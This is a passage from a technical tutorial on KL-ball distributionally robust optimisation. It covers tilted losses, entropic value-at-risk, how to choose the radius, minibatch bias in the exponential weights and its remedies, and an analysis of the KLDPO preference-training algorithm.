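The approximation can also underestimate the worst expected loss. Suppose 99 of 100 examples have a loss of 0 and one has a loss of 1. At a radius of 0.1, the approximation gives 0.054, but the true value is 0.080. A neglected minority produces this pattern of a few large losses among many small ones, so the approximation is least reliable in the cases that motivate the method.

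The variance-based approximation can also fall when a loss rises, because variance counts low losses as spread just as it does high ones. At a radius of 0.439, raising the lowest of the four losses from 0 to 0.1 lowers the approximation from 2.547 to 2.541, so a training program that minimised it directly could lower its objective by making a good prediction worse. The exact robust loss never falls when an individual loss rises, because no weight is negative.

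Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, proved an expansion of this kind for a broad family of divergences when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They interpret the second term as a regulariser that discourages models with high-variance losses. They also point out that the variance is generally not convex in the parameters, even if every loss is. The exact robust loss is still convex in that case, which is a practical reason to minimise it instead of the approximation.

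### Tilted losses

Papers on the penalised form often use the inverse of the temperature. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, define the t-tilted loss as

(1/t) log((1/n) Σ exp(t l_i))

which is the penalised value with t = 1/λ. A large t is thus a low temperature, and t = 0 means ordinary average-loss training. (The definition also allows negative t, which favours examples with low loss and serves a different purpose.) The name comes from exponential tilting, the statistician's term for multiplying a distribution by an exponential factor and rescaling it.

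"Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization" proves that, for generalised linear models (a class that includes linear and logistic regression), raising t never increases the trained model's largest loss or the variance of its losses, and never decreases its average loss. The theorems do not cover neural networks, though the paper's experiments do.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory and includes a theorem about the weights, again for generalised linear models. For fixed losses, a higher t makes the weights less even. But training at a slightly higher t also evens out the losses, so the new model's weights, computed at the old t, are more even than before. The two effects oppose each other, and the temperature alone does not determine how uneven the weights will be at the end of training. The implied radius of the trained model measures this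 unevenness and takes one line of code to compute.

Low temperatures also make optimisation harder, because a small change in θ can move most of the weight from one example to another. In Li and colleagues' convergence results for full-data training, the step size has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t once t is large. But in their 2020 experiments, training took at most twice as many iterations as ordinary training for every t they tried.

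### Entropic value-at-risk

The constrained form has its own name in finance. Entropic value-at-risk at level α, which Li and colleagues credit to Ahmadi-Javid (2012), is

min over λ > 0 of {λ log((1/n) Σ exp(l_i/λ)) + λ log(1/α)}

This is the dual problem with ρ = log(1/α), so a radius of 0.693 corresponds to α = 0.5 and a radius of 3.00 to α = 0.05. Li and colleagues show that minimising this quantity over θ is equivalent to minimising a tilted loss at some t that α determines only implicitly. This is the end-of-training match described above.

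Two older risk measures use the same level α. Value-at-risk is the smallest threshold that at most a fraction α of the losses exceed. Conditional value-at-risk is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses, where one loss counts only in part if αn is not a whole number. For the four losses at α = 0.5, value-at-risk is 1, conditional value-at-risk is 2.5 and entropic value-at-risk is 2.70.

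The worst-case expected loss over the KL ball of radius log(1/α) is never lower than the conditional value-at-risk at level α. Conditional value-at-risk is itself a worst case, in which the adversary may multiply the probability of any example by at most 1/α. Under that cap, log(n q_i) is at most log(1/α) for every example with positive weight, and so is its expected value under q, which is the KL divergence. Every distribution that satisfies the cap therefore lies in the KL ball, so the maximum over the ball is at least as high. The ball also contains distributions that break the cap, such as the exponential weights that put 0.77 on the worst of the four examples when the cap is 0.5.

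A modeller who only wants to protect the worst half of the data could minimise conditional value-at-risk and avoid the extra pessimism. However, this gives no weight to examples outside the worst half, and the objective has kinks where examples enter or leave that half. Exponential weights change smoothly and are positive for every example.

### Bernstein approximations

Engineers often want a constraint such as H ≤ 0 to hold with high probability, say at least 1 − β. Such chance constraints are usually not convex. The Bernstein approximation of Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) replaces them with a stricter constraint that is easier to handle. Hu and Hong found that this stricter constraint is the same as requiring the largest expected value of H over a KL ball of radius ρ to be at most zero, if β = exp(−ρ).

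If the worst expected training loss at radius ρ is c, then at most a fraction exp(−ρ) of the training examples have losses above c. Hu and Hong suggest using this correspondence to help choose the radius. A 5% limit on the fraction of losses above c gives a radius of about 3.0 and a 1% limit gives 4.6, while a radius of 0.5 corresponds to a limit of 61%. However, these limits apply under the reference distribution, so they help control the tail of the existing losses but don't indicate how far the population might move.

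They also worked out what happens when the chance constraint itself has to hold for every distribution in the ball. The limit under the reference distribution then has to be much tighter. To keep violations at 5% throughout the ball, the reference distribution can have only these rates:

| Radius | Highest violation rate under the reference distribution |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.81% |
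| 0.1 | 0.27% |
| 1 | about 4 in 100 billion |

A radius's strictness is easier to judge from the error rate it allows on the original data than from the radius itself. Even at a radius of 0.1, a classifier that must keep its error rate at or below 5% under every reweighting in the ball can misclassify at most 0.27% of the original data.

### A radius for sampling error

The confidence-set radius of Ben-Tal and colleagues grows with the number of categories m, because its chi-squared quantile has m − 1 degrees of freedom. This radius is larger than necessary if the aim is only to bound the expected loss, because the expected loss is a single number and one degree of freedom is enough.

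With the divergence in the units used here, the radius of Duchi and colleagues at 95% confidence is

ρ = 3.84/(2n)

where 3.84 is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. At n = 1,000 the radius is 0.0019. The highest and lowest expected losses over that ball form a confidence interval whose coverage approaches 95% as n grows. For an upper bound alone, they use the 90% quantile, 2.71, which gives a radius of 0.0014.

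Under the variance approximation, setting ρ = 3.84/(2n) gives a worst expected loss of about m + 1.96s/√n, which is the upper end of the ordinary 95% confidence interval for an average.

*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) compares the two calibrations in simulation. In each of 1,000 trials, Lam drew 30 observations of a product's demand and computed an interval for the expected loss of a fixed order quantity. With m − 1 degrees of freedom, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 99.6% of the time when demand had five possible levels, and every time when it had ten. With one degree of freedom, coverage was close to 95%. Lam reversed the arguments of the divergence, but at small radii the two directions agree to leading order, and the theorems of Duchi and colleagues cover both.

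Lam also noticed that the smaller ball usually does not contain the true distribution. If the data are continuous, it never does, because the ball contains only reweightings of the observed examples, and the true distribution assigns zero probability to that finite set of points. The bound on the expected loss still holds, so using this ball does not require the common justification for KL balls, that they probably contain the true distribution.

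The formula applies to a model fixed in advance, or to the lowest expected loss that any model in the class can reach, provided that only one model reaches it. Lam shows that covering every candidate model at once generally requires a larger radius, which depends on how the losses of different models vary together.

A radius of 0.0019 allows only very mild reweighting. The adversary could discard about two examples in 1,000. The matching temperature is about 16 standard deviations of the loss, so an example whose loss is three standard deviations above another's gets only 1.2 times its weight. On the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, the formula gives a radius of 0.0004, about 11,000 times smaller than the 4.45 needed to cover a shift to only the 56 images of waterbirds on land. As n grows, the radius goes to zero and the problem approaches average-loss training, even if the population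 is about to change.

### A radius for an expected shift

If the modeller can describe a plausible change, the radius follows from the definition of the divergence. Suppose a group now has share p of the data and might come to have share r, while everything within the group and within the rest keeps its proportions. The distribution after the change has a divergence of

r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

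from the data. For the waterbirds on land, with p = 56/4,795, this gives:

| Future share of waterbirds on land | Radius needed |
|---|---|
| 1.2% (as in training) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1.54 |
| 100% | 4.45 |

Making all four groups equally common, which also means many fewer landbirds on land, needs a radius of 1.00.

These radii are much smaller than 4.45, since few people expect to see only waterbirds on land, but they are still demanding. With a single error among the 4,795 images and a radius of 1, the worst-case error rate is 17%, because the adversary can put all the extra weight on that one image instead of spreading it over a group.

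The modeller has to choose the numbers in the first column by judgement, because training data can't supply them. A modeller who knows which group will grow, and by how much, can reweight that group directly and doesn't need an adversary. The KL ball is useful when the size of the change is easier to guess than its direction. The calculation then serves as a benchmark, showing that a given radius is large enough for a change of a certain size, whichever group it affects.

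### Choosing a tolerable loss instead

Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, avoid choosing a radius. The modeller fixes a tolerable loss τ, and the method looks for the smallest λ such that, for every distribution Q over the examples,

E_Q[l] ≤ τ + λ D(Q‖P)

The loss may exceed the target when the population changes, but by at most λ per unit of divergence. The approach is a form of robust satisficing, which aims for a good enough result and then makes it as insensitive to change as possible.

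Moving the divergence to the left side and taking the maximum over Q turns the condition into

λ log((1/n) Σ exp(l_i/λ)) ≤ τ

The left side is the penalised value, which falls as λ rises, so a program can find the smallest λ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For the four losses and a target of 2, λ is about 1.13. The expected loss is therefore at most 2 + 1.13 × 0.693 = 2.79 on any half of the data, or under any other reweighting within a radius of 0.693. The exact worst case within that radius is 2.70. Training chooses θ to minimise this smallest λ, and the problem is convex if the losses are.

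This method solves for λ, and a low value is a sign of a robust model because it means losses grow slowly as the population changes. In the penalised form, the modeller fixes λ in advance, and a low value means a strong adversary.

Cui and colleagues also use λ as a score for comparing classifiers, which they call the Fragility Index. In their example, both classifiers give the two positive cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The first gives the two negative cases 0.2 and 0.7, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Both have an accuracy of 75% and rank three of the four positive–negative pairs correctly. The index replaces the loss with the negative case's probability minus the positive case's, for every pair. With a target of zero, the index is 0.073 for the first classifier and 0.163 for the second, which makes its one ranking mistake more confidently.

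If the target τ is below the lowest average loss that any model can reach, no λ satisfies the condition, because it already fails at Q = P, where the divergence is zero. If τ is too high, a useless model can meet it. For example, a two-class classifier that always gives each class a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy loss of log 2, or about 0.693, on every example, so without regularisation it meets any target at or above that value with λ = 0. A sensible target lies between these limits, and training on the average loss first gives a good estimate of the lower one.

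As losses fall during training, λ falls faster. If all four losses drop by a fifth, the smallest λ for a target of 2 falls from 1.13 to 0.31, and the weights at that temperature concentrate on the worst example. Once no loss exceeds 2, λ reaches zero and there is nothing left for the method to improve. The method's main attraction seems to be that a tolerable loss is easier than a KL divergence to discuss with the people who will use a model. The method does not identify which changes in the population to expect, and its guarantee weakens steadily as the change gets larger.

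### Validation needs shifted data

The usual way to set λ is to train with several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. In their 2020 experiments with positive tilts, Li and colleagues tried eight values of t between 0.1 and 200, which correspond to temperatures between 10 and 0.005. At the lowest temperature, a loss gap of 0.1 multiplies the weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A grid this wide is reasonable when the scale of the losses differs from task to task. A grid of radii would avoid the problem of differences in scale, because the radius does not depend on the scale of the losses.

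The choice of held-out data matters more. If they come from the same population as the training data and the score is the average loss, validation selects the model with the lowest average loss, which is what ordinary training already aims for. A robust model might still be selected because it overfits less, but the score doesn't measure its performance after a shift. To select for robustness, the modeller needs validation data from a changed population, or group labels on the validation set so that the score can be the loss of the worst group. Labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling all the training data, but someone still has to define the groups, and the chosen temperature will suit those groups better than any that nobody thought of.

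## Computing the weights from small batches

The exponential weights depend on the loss of every training example at the current parameters. A program that has all these losses can compute the exact weights quickly. However, neural networks train on one small batch at a time, and weights computed from the batch alone correspond to a different, less robust objective.

### With every loss available

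Exponentials can overflow, meaning that they exceed the largest number the computer can store. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, point out that at a temperature of 0.01 this happens for values above about 7.1 in double precision and 0.89 in single precision. The standard cure is to subtract the largest loss first:

λ log M(λ) = l_max + λ log((1/n) Σ exp((l_i − l_max)/λ))

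This is exact. No exponential on the right exceeds 1, and the largest loss contributes exactly 1, so the sum can't round to zero. The exponentials of some very low losses may round to zero, but the weights of those losses are negligible.

With a fixed radius ρ, the program also has to find the temperature λ. It first checks whether ρ is large enough to make λ zero. If not, it solves D(Q_λ‖P) = ρ by bisection, which works because the divergence falls as λ rises.

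Bisection needs an upper limit for λ. Let R be the gap between the largest and smallest losses. The variance of the losses is at most R²/4 under any weighting, so integrating dD/db = b · Var(l) shows that the divergence is at most R²/(8λ²). The temperature λ therefore lies between 0 and R/√(8ρ).

For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a radius of 0.439, the upper limit on λ is 1.60. The midpoint, 0.80, gives a divergence of 0.587, so λ must be higher. The next midpoint, 1.20, gives 0.335, so λ must be lower. The third midpoint, 1.00, is correct to two decimals. Thirty halvings narrow the interval by a factor of about a billion and require no further model runs because the losses are stored.

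For small convex problems, Kocuk's conic form is an alternative to bisection. It uses the exponential cone, which consists of the triples (x₁, x₂, x₃) with x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ exp(x₃/x₂), plus their limit points. Requiring (1/n, q_i, −δ_i) to lie in this cone means requiring q_i log(n q_i) ≤ δ_i, and adding the constraint Σ δ_i ≤ ρ gives the KL ball. This form also allows whole-number decisions, such as how many items to order, which gradient methods can't handle. But it needs one cone per possible outcome, and Kocuk's stock-ordering test drew only 100 training samples.

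For a neural network the arithmetic is cheap, but computing n losses before every update is not.

### Why a batch gives the wrong answer

The average loss over a random batch is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average over the full dataset. The same is true of the average exponential, M(λ). But the robust loss takes the logarithm of M(λ). Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the batch logarithms is at most the logarithm of the full average (Jensen's inequality), so batch estimates of the robust loss are too low on average.

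The four losses make this concrete. At λ = 1, the table averages over every possible batch of each size, drawn without repeats.

| Batch size | Average penalised value | Average weight on the loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.847 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 1.985 | 0.554 |
| 4 (all the data) | 2.054 | 0.644 |

In a batch of one, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the loss itself. Training is then ordinary average-loss training, whatever the temperature.

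With batches of two, the average weights have a divergence of 0.156 from uniform, compared with 0.439 for the exact weights. Exact weights at λ = 2 have a similar divergence of 0.141, so small batches act much like a higher temperature. They can also change which model scores better. The rival model's loss of 1.9 on every example is lower than the first model's exact value of 2.054 but higher than its batch average of 1.847.

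Levy, Carmon and colleagues (*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2020) trace the bias to the dual problem. The exact objective uses one set of multipliers for all the data, whereas a batch method picks the best multipliers for each batch separately, so the average batch objective is at most the exact one. They also show that the batch gradient is an unbiased gradient of this average batch objective. Training for longer doesn't remove the bias, because training minimises the average batch objective instead of the exact one.

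Lowering the temperature can't fully compensate, because weight cannot move between batches when the weights in each batch sum to one. With batches of k examples, no example's average weight can exceed k times its uniform weight, so the implied radius cannot exceed log k. This limit applies to any method that normalises within a batch, including KLDPO, a robust version of direct preference optimisation.

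On Waterbirds, about 31% of random batches of 32 images contain at least one of the 56 waterbirds on land, so even at a temperature of zero, this group can't receive more than about 31% of the total weight. With batches of 128, the limit rises to 78%.

Fixing the radius within each batch doesn't help either. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) solves for the exact KL weights on a sample of the data. If the sample is a pair of examples and the radius is 0.439, the higher loss gets a weight of 0.93, however small the gap between the two. The worst expected loss averages 2.22 over all pairs of the four losses, but the true value is 2.49.

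The divergence inside a batch of k examples never exceeds log k. If the target radius is larger than that, a program that adjusts λ by gradient steps, using the divergence inside each batch, lowers λ at every step until λ reaches zero or some floor. At the radius of 4.45 that covers the waterbirds on land, this happens with any batch of 85 images or fewer.

### How the error depends on the temperature

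A second-order expansion gives the approximate size of the bias. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) derives such formulas for classifiers that estimate a softmax normaliser from a sample of the classes. For a random batch of k training examples, the same expansion gives

bias ≈ −λ · V/(2k)

where V is the variance of the exponentials exp(l_i/λ) divided by the square of their mean. Suppose that a large dataset contains the losses 0, 1, 2 and 3 in equal proportions. At λ = 1, V is 0.92, and the bias with batches of 32 is about −0.014, which hardly matters.

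But V can grow extremely fast as the temperature falls. If the losses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then V = exp(s²/λ²) − 1. The batch needed to estimate the average exponential with a standard error of 10% is 100 · V examples:

| Temperature | V | Batch size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2s | 0.28 | 28 |
| s | 1.72 | 172 |
| s/2 | 53.6 | 5,360 |
| s/3 | 8,102 | about 810,000 |

At low temperatures, most of the average comes from rare examples with very high losses, and most batches contain none of them. Real losses aren't normal, and V can't exceed n − 1 in a finite dataset, but this is still a strong reason to doubt claims that a small-batch method works at a very low temperature.

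The bias also appears in reinforcement learning, where a robust method must estimate worst cases from sampled outcomes. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) notes that, because of it, methods without a model of the environment usually need many samples in every update, and that this number grows polynomially with the required accuracy.

### Larger batches

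The simplest remedy is to enlarge the batch until the bias is acceptably small. Levy and colleagues work out how large the batch must be, but their main theorems cover conditional value-at-risk and the chi-squared divergence, which measures squared differences in probability instead of log ratios. They cover KL balls only through a general theorem about divergences, which bounds the bias by a constant divided by the batch size k, provided that the loss quantiles change smoothly. For convex losses, reaching an error of ε then takes batches of order 1/ε and about 1/ε³ gradient evaluations in total.

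The smoothness condition is a weak point for the purposes of robust training. If a neglected minority has losses far above everyone else's, the quantiles jump where the minority begins, and a large jump makes the bound loose. (A finite dataset always has small jumps, and Levy and colleagues discuss how to relax the condition for that case.)

They also analyse multilevel Monte Carlo, which gets the benefit of a large batch with less computation. The program usually draws a small batch and occasionally a much larger one. It computes the robust gradient on the batch, subtracts the average of the robust gradients on its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing a batch of that size. Adding this correction to a small-batch gradient gives the same expected gradient as the largest permitted batch, while the expected number of examples grows only with the logarithm of that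 batch's size.

For conditional value-at-risk and the penalised chi-squared objective, this correction achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. In practice, it added so much noise that ordinary batches did better. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the bias was negligible even with batches of 10. Their stochastic methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than full-data training. These results are encouraging, but they are for other divergences, whose weights don't grow exponentially with the loss.

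### A running estimate of the normaliser

A batch contains too few examples to estimate M(λ), but a training run uses thousands of batches, so the program can keep a running estimate u across them and weight each example by exp(l_i/λ)/u. If u equals the true average, which is 7.798 for the four losses at λ = 1, even batches of one give the right gradient in expectation. An example with a loss of 3 then gets its exact weight, 2.58 times the uniform weight.

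M(λ) changes as the model learns, so *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* averages the normalisers of a fixed number of recent batches. According to this 2021 paper, averaging over too few batches risks underestimating the normaliser when high-weight examples are rare, while too many brings in out-of-date weights.

Qi, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, correct for the drift directly. Their method, COVER, draws an example and computes its loss twice, under the new parameters (l_new) and under the previous ones (l_old). It then updates the estimate:

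u ← exp(l_new/λ) + (1 − a)(u − exp(l_old/λ))

The constant a lies between 0 and 1. When a = 1, the method discards the old estimate. When a is small, it keeps most of the old estimate and adds the change in the example's exponential, so the estimate stays current as the model changes. COVER estimates the average of exp(l_i/λ)∇l_i in the same way. Each step moves θ in the direction opposite to this second estimate divided by u.

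The second estimate has as many entries as the model has parameters, d, so memory use is proportional to d and doesn't depend on the number of examples. The method works with constant batch sizes. For non-convex losses, it needs about 1/ε³ examples to reduce the expected size of the gradient to ε. (The paper gives 1/ε^(3/2) because its ε bounds the squared gradient.) A restarted version, RECOVER, is faster under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least 2μ times the gap between the current and best objective values. RECOVER needs about 1/(με) examples to reduce this gap to ε.

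These rates omit constants that can be enormous. The analysis subtracts an upper limit on the loss, l_max, to keep the exponentials bounded, much as the exact calculation subtracts the largest loss. The shifted average can then be as small as exp(−l_max/λ), where the slope of λ log u is λ exp(l_max/λ). For l_max = 3, this slope is about 20 at λ = 1 and about a trillion at λ = 0.1. The theory covers both temperatures, but at the lower one the constant is too large for it to give a useful estimate of training time.

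Qi and colleagues compared RECOVER with five other methods for the same objective on four image datasets with classes of unequal size. RECOVER saved days of training on the largest dataset, iNaturalist, which has 265,213 images. On the smallest, which has 3,000 images, a method that stored explicit weights was about as fast as RECOVER.

They also compared robust training with average-loss training. One test used a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which half the classes had a tenth as many images as the rest. RECOVER raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 80.9%. It also did better in most of the other comparisons, but on one version of CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 44.5%. They used λ = 5 in the speed tests and chose λ from values between 1 and 100 in the accuracy tests. At λ = 5, a loss gap of 1 multiplies the weight by only 1.22, so these experiments don't test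 the low temperatures at which small batches cause the most trouble.

### Learning the temperature during training

When the radius is fixed, the temperature λ must be optimised too. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, run stochastic descent on θ and λ together, using running estimates like those in COVER. λ falls when the weights are too even for the radius and rises when they are too uneven. Many small, noisy updates replace bisection and continue as the losses change.

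The method also needs a floor λ₀ on the temperature, since the objective is not smooth near zero. The floor is equivalent to adding a small KL penalty to the constrained problem, so the solution is slightly less robust than the radius alone would make it. But if the optimal temperature is above the floor, the penalty only lowers the objective by the constant λ₀ρ, and the weights are exactly those of the KL ball.

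Their comparison of methods for the KL-constrained problem shows what each one costs:

| Approach | Stored beyond the model | Batch size | Examples, convex losses | Examples, non-convex losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Nothing that grows with n | Order 1/ε | 1/ε³ | None given |
| Running estimates, simple version | Order d | Constant | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Running estimates, faster version | Order d | Constant | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
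| Explicit weights, fastest version | n weights | Constant | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |

For convex losses, ε is the gap to the best objective value, and for non-convex losses, the size of the gradient. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Halving ε takes eight times as many examples when the rate is 1/ε³ and sixteen times as many when it is 1/ε⁴. The faster version computes gradients at two sets of parameters in every step, and Qi and colleagues consider the simpler version more practical for deep learning.

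### Explicit weights for every example

Another approach stores the adversary's weights and updates them alongside the model. Such methods are called primal–dual. In the penalised form, a natural update maximises the adversary's objective minus a charge for moving too far from the current weights, measured by KL divergence. With step size η, this gives

new q_i ∝ (q_i · exp(η l_i))^(1/(1 + ηλ))

A high loss raises an example's weight, and the outer power pulls all the weights back towards uniform. If the losses stay fixed, the weights converge to the exponential weights at temperature λ. With the four losses, η = 1 and λ = 1, the weight on the highest loss rises from 0.250 to 0.455, 0.555 and 0.601 in three updates, and its limit is 0.644.

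Because the weights persist between batches, their total can differ from one batch to another. A million single-precision weights take only four megabytes, far less than a large neural network, so two other problems seem more serious than the usual objection about storing n weights. First, a straightforward implementation takes time proportional to n to normalise the weights at every step. Second, Qi and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that the variance can be n times as large when the program draws examples uniformly and multiplies their gradients by n q_i as when it draws them in proportion to their weights. Drawing by weight avoids this increase but requires extra computation.

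Stored weights also go out of date. During many passes over a small dataset, each weight can be updated frequently to reflect its example's current loss. A single pass over a large dataset visits each example only once, so the updated weight is never used.

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) presents ALSO, a deep learning optimiser that keeps an explicit weight vector and has convergence guarantees for a family of divergences that includes KL. Earlier analyses often excluded weights close to zero to keep the divergence bounded, but the theory behind ALSO doesn't require this exclusion.

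### Dropping the logarithm

When the temperature is fixed, minimising the average exponential instead of its logarithm avoids the bias. The same θ minimises both because the logarithm is an increasing function. Batches estimate the average exponential without bias because it is an ordinary average over examples.

Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, use this to restore the effect of the temperature when data arrive one example at a time. In terms of λ, the loss for each example becomes λ exp(l_i/λ), and its gradient is exp(l_i/λ)∇l_i. The expected gradient has the same direction as the robust loss's gradient but is M(λ) times as long.

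That factor makes the learning rate hard to choose. It is 7.8 for the four losses at λ = 1, and it falls to 1.5 if the losses all drop to a quarter of their values. A learning rate small enough for the start of training is therefore about five times too small later on. The size of individual steps varies much more. At λ = 0.1, an example with a loss of 3 has its gradient multiplied by about 10 trillion.

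Yıldırım and colleagues tested the idea on two synthetic problems. In one, they trained a linear classifier for 4,000 updates to detect a rare class that made up 10% of the data stream. At a temperature of 5, it found more of the rare points than average-loss training did, but raised more false alarms. They had to cut the learning rate to a fifth of its usual value for plain gradient descent, and to two fifths for Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. In the other problem, they fitted a line to data of which 10% came from a second, parallel line. At a temperature of 2, the fitted line lay between the two, with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than in ordinary training. These experiments show that the temperature has an effect at batch size one, but two linear toy problems are little evidence about neural networks.

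### Capping the exponential

Another option is to keep the normaliser as a variable. The dual that retains both multipliers, ν and λ, contains the average of exp((l_i − ν)/λ) with no logarithm around it, so single examples give unbiased gradients for θ, ν and λ. An example's weight relative to uniform is exp((l_i − ν)/λ), where ν replaces the running estimate u.

Levy and colleagues discuss this kind of method as dual SGM. In their 2022 comparison, Qi and colleagues list it at 1/ε² for convex losses, although they say in the text that the original guarantee covers only conditional value-at-risk and the penalised chi-squared objective. The practical danger is that ν lags behind the losses. If ν starts at zero in the four-loss example, the highest loss gets 20 times its uniform weight at λ = 1 instead of the correct 2.6 times.

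Gladin and colleagues remove this danger by replacing each exponential with a function that grows more slowly. With x_i = exp((l_i − ν)/λ), they use log(1 + δx_i)/δ in place of x_i, where δ is a small positive constant. The relative weight of an example becomes

x_i/(1 + δx_i)

which never exceeds 1/δ. This is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty with a modified divergence that forbids larger weights, which they call Safe KL. The new objective is convex whenever the losses are. Its gradients are unbiased, so its error relative to the exact robust loss doesn't depend on the batch size.

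For the four losses at λ = 1, the exact value is 2.054. The new objective is 1.955 with δ = 0.1 and 2.053 with δ = 0.001. Both are closer than the 1.847 from batches of two, and neither changes when the program processes one example at a time.

Capping the weights prevents overflow but slows optimisation. For convex losses, their bound on the error after N steps has one term proportional to 1/(δ√N) and another proportional to δ(1 + V), where V is the largest relative variance of the exponentials over all the models considered. The best δ and the resulting error both shrink like N^(−1/4), so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ steps. The theorem also requires δ to be below 1/(2(1 + V)). For normal losses at a temperature of s/2, this limit is already below 0.01, so a low temperature still requires many steps.

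Their experiments mostly support this. They trained a linear model to predict house prices from 20,640 records, at temperatures λ of 0.2, 1 and 5, and compared the capped weights with weights normalised within each batch. With batches of 1,000, the two methods reached similar values of the exact robust loss. With batches of 10 or 100, the capped method usually did better, except at λ = 0.2, where all the configurations performed about equally. A δ of 0.1 left a noticeable error and 0.00001 slowed training, so 0.001 was the best compromise.

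They also compared the capped exponential with dropping the logarithm, on a related robust objective for classifying handwritten digits when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In an example run, the version without a logarithm diverged during the first pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.001 and needed a rate of 0.0001, while the capped version trained at 0.01. In one setting with a temperature of 1, the final objective was 0.81 without the logarithm and 0.50 with δ = 0.01. These figures measure how well each method minimises the robust loss, not whether minimising it gives a better classifier.

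With any of these methods, a modeller can pause updates and compute all the current losses in one pass over the training set, then use them to calculate the exact normaliser and weights. Comparing the exact normaliser with the running estimate, or the exact weights with the average weights from the batches, shows how much robustness the approximation has lost at that point in training.

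## Fixing the temperature in language-model preference training

KLDPO, short for Kullback–Leibler direct preference optimisation, applies the KL ball to the answer pairs used to train a language model. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for models whose future users have different preferences from those reflected in the training labels. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, instead use robust optimisation to cope with noisy pairs. In KLDPO, the adversary reweights the training pairs within a radius ρ to raise the expected DPO loss. The KLDPO paper's theory addresses this problem, but its training algorithm solves a different one and doesn't use ρ.

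### The exact conditions and the algorithm

An appendix to the paper derives the worst-case distribution from the Lagrangian used earlier. When each pair starts with probability 1/n, the weights are

q_i = (1/n) exp((l_i − μ − λ)/λ)

and the multipliers have to satisfy λ ≥ 0 and two equations:

Σ q_i = 1

Σ q_i (l_i − μ − λ)/λ = ρ

The fraction in the second equation equals log(n q_i), so the left side is the KL divergence from uniform weights. When the optimal temperature is positive, the two equations determine both multipliers.

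The algorithm replaces these equations with a shortcut. At every step it computes

q_i ∝ exp((l_i − l̄)/λ)

where l̄ is the average loss. It then adds up the weighted losses, Σ q_i l_i, and takes a gradient step. The temperature λ, which Xu and colleagues write as τ in the algorithm, is a number that the user picks before training.

Because the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality and the first equation imply that μ + λ is at least the average loss l̄, and the algorithm uses l̄ in place of the unknown μ + λ. This doesn't change the normalised weights, because it scales every weight by the same factor. The exact value of μ + λ is λ log M(λ), the penalised value from earlier sections. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 3 at λ = 1, that is 2.054, while the average loss is 1.5. Using 1.5 makes every weight 1.74 times too large, and normalising removes this factor, leaving the exact exponential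 weights at temperature λ.

The main omission is the second equation, because nothing in the algorithm adjusts λ to keep the divergence at ρ. Even with the whole dataset and the correct gradient, the algorithm would solve the penalised form instead of the constrained one. The paper includes the one-dimensional dual problem that determines λ, but uses it only to prove an error bound. Solving for λ by bisection would have taken little computation, and the method of Jin and colleagues for reinforcement learning from human feedback already finds the temperature from the current losses. Doing so would control the radius within each batch, although the bias from small batches would remain.

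### Which pairs share a normaliser

Large training runs split each batch among several processors, and each processor may hold only a few pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore collect the losses from all the processors before computing the weights. They explain that an average loss over a few pairs would be too noisy.

That explanation is puzzling, because the average loss cancels when the weights are normalised. Collecting the losses helps only if the program also uses them in the normaliser, or if it doesn't normalise at all. Without normalisation, the four losses' weights would total 1.74 at λ = 1 and about 817,000 at λ = 0.1, so the size of the updates would depend heavily on the temperature. The algorithm specifies the weights only up to proportionality, so they most likely sum to one over the collected batch.

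The LLaMA experiments used batches of 128 pairs, and a smaller GPT-2 experiment used batches of 64. The GPT-2 runs used a single processor and accumulated gradients over two steps. Collecting losses across processors doesn't combine successive steps, so each set of weights in those runs probably covered 32 pairs. The implied radius within a batch of k pairs can't exceed log k, so the limits are 4.85 for 128 pairs and 3.47 for 32.

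### The implied radius during training

In the earlier examples, a fixed temperature gave less robustness as the losses became more similar. But in preference training, all pairs start with the same loss, so the implied radius starts at zero and grows as the losses spread out.

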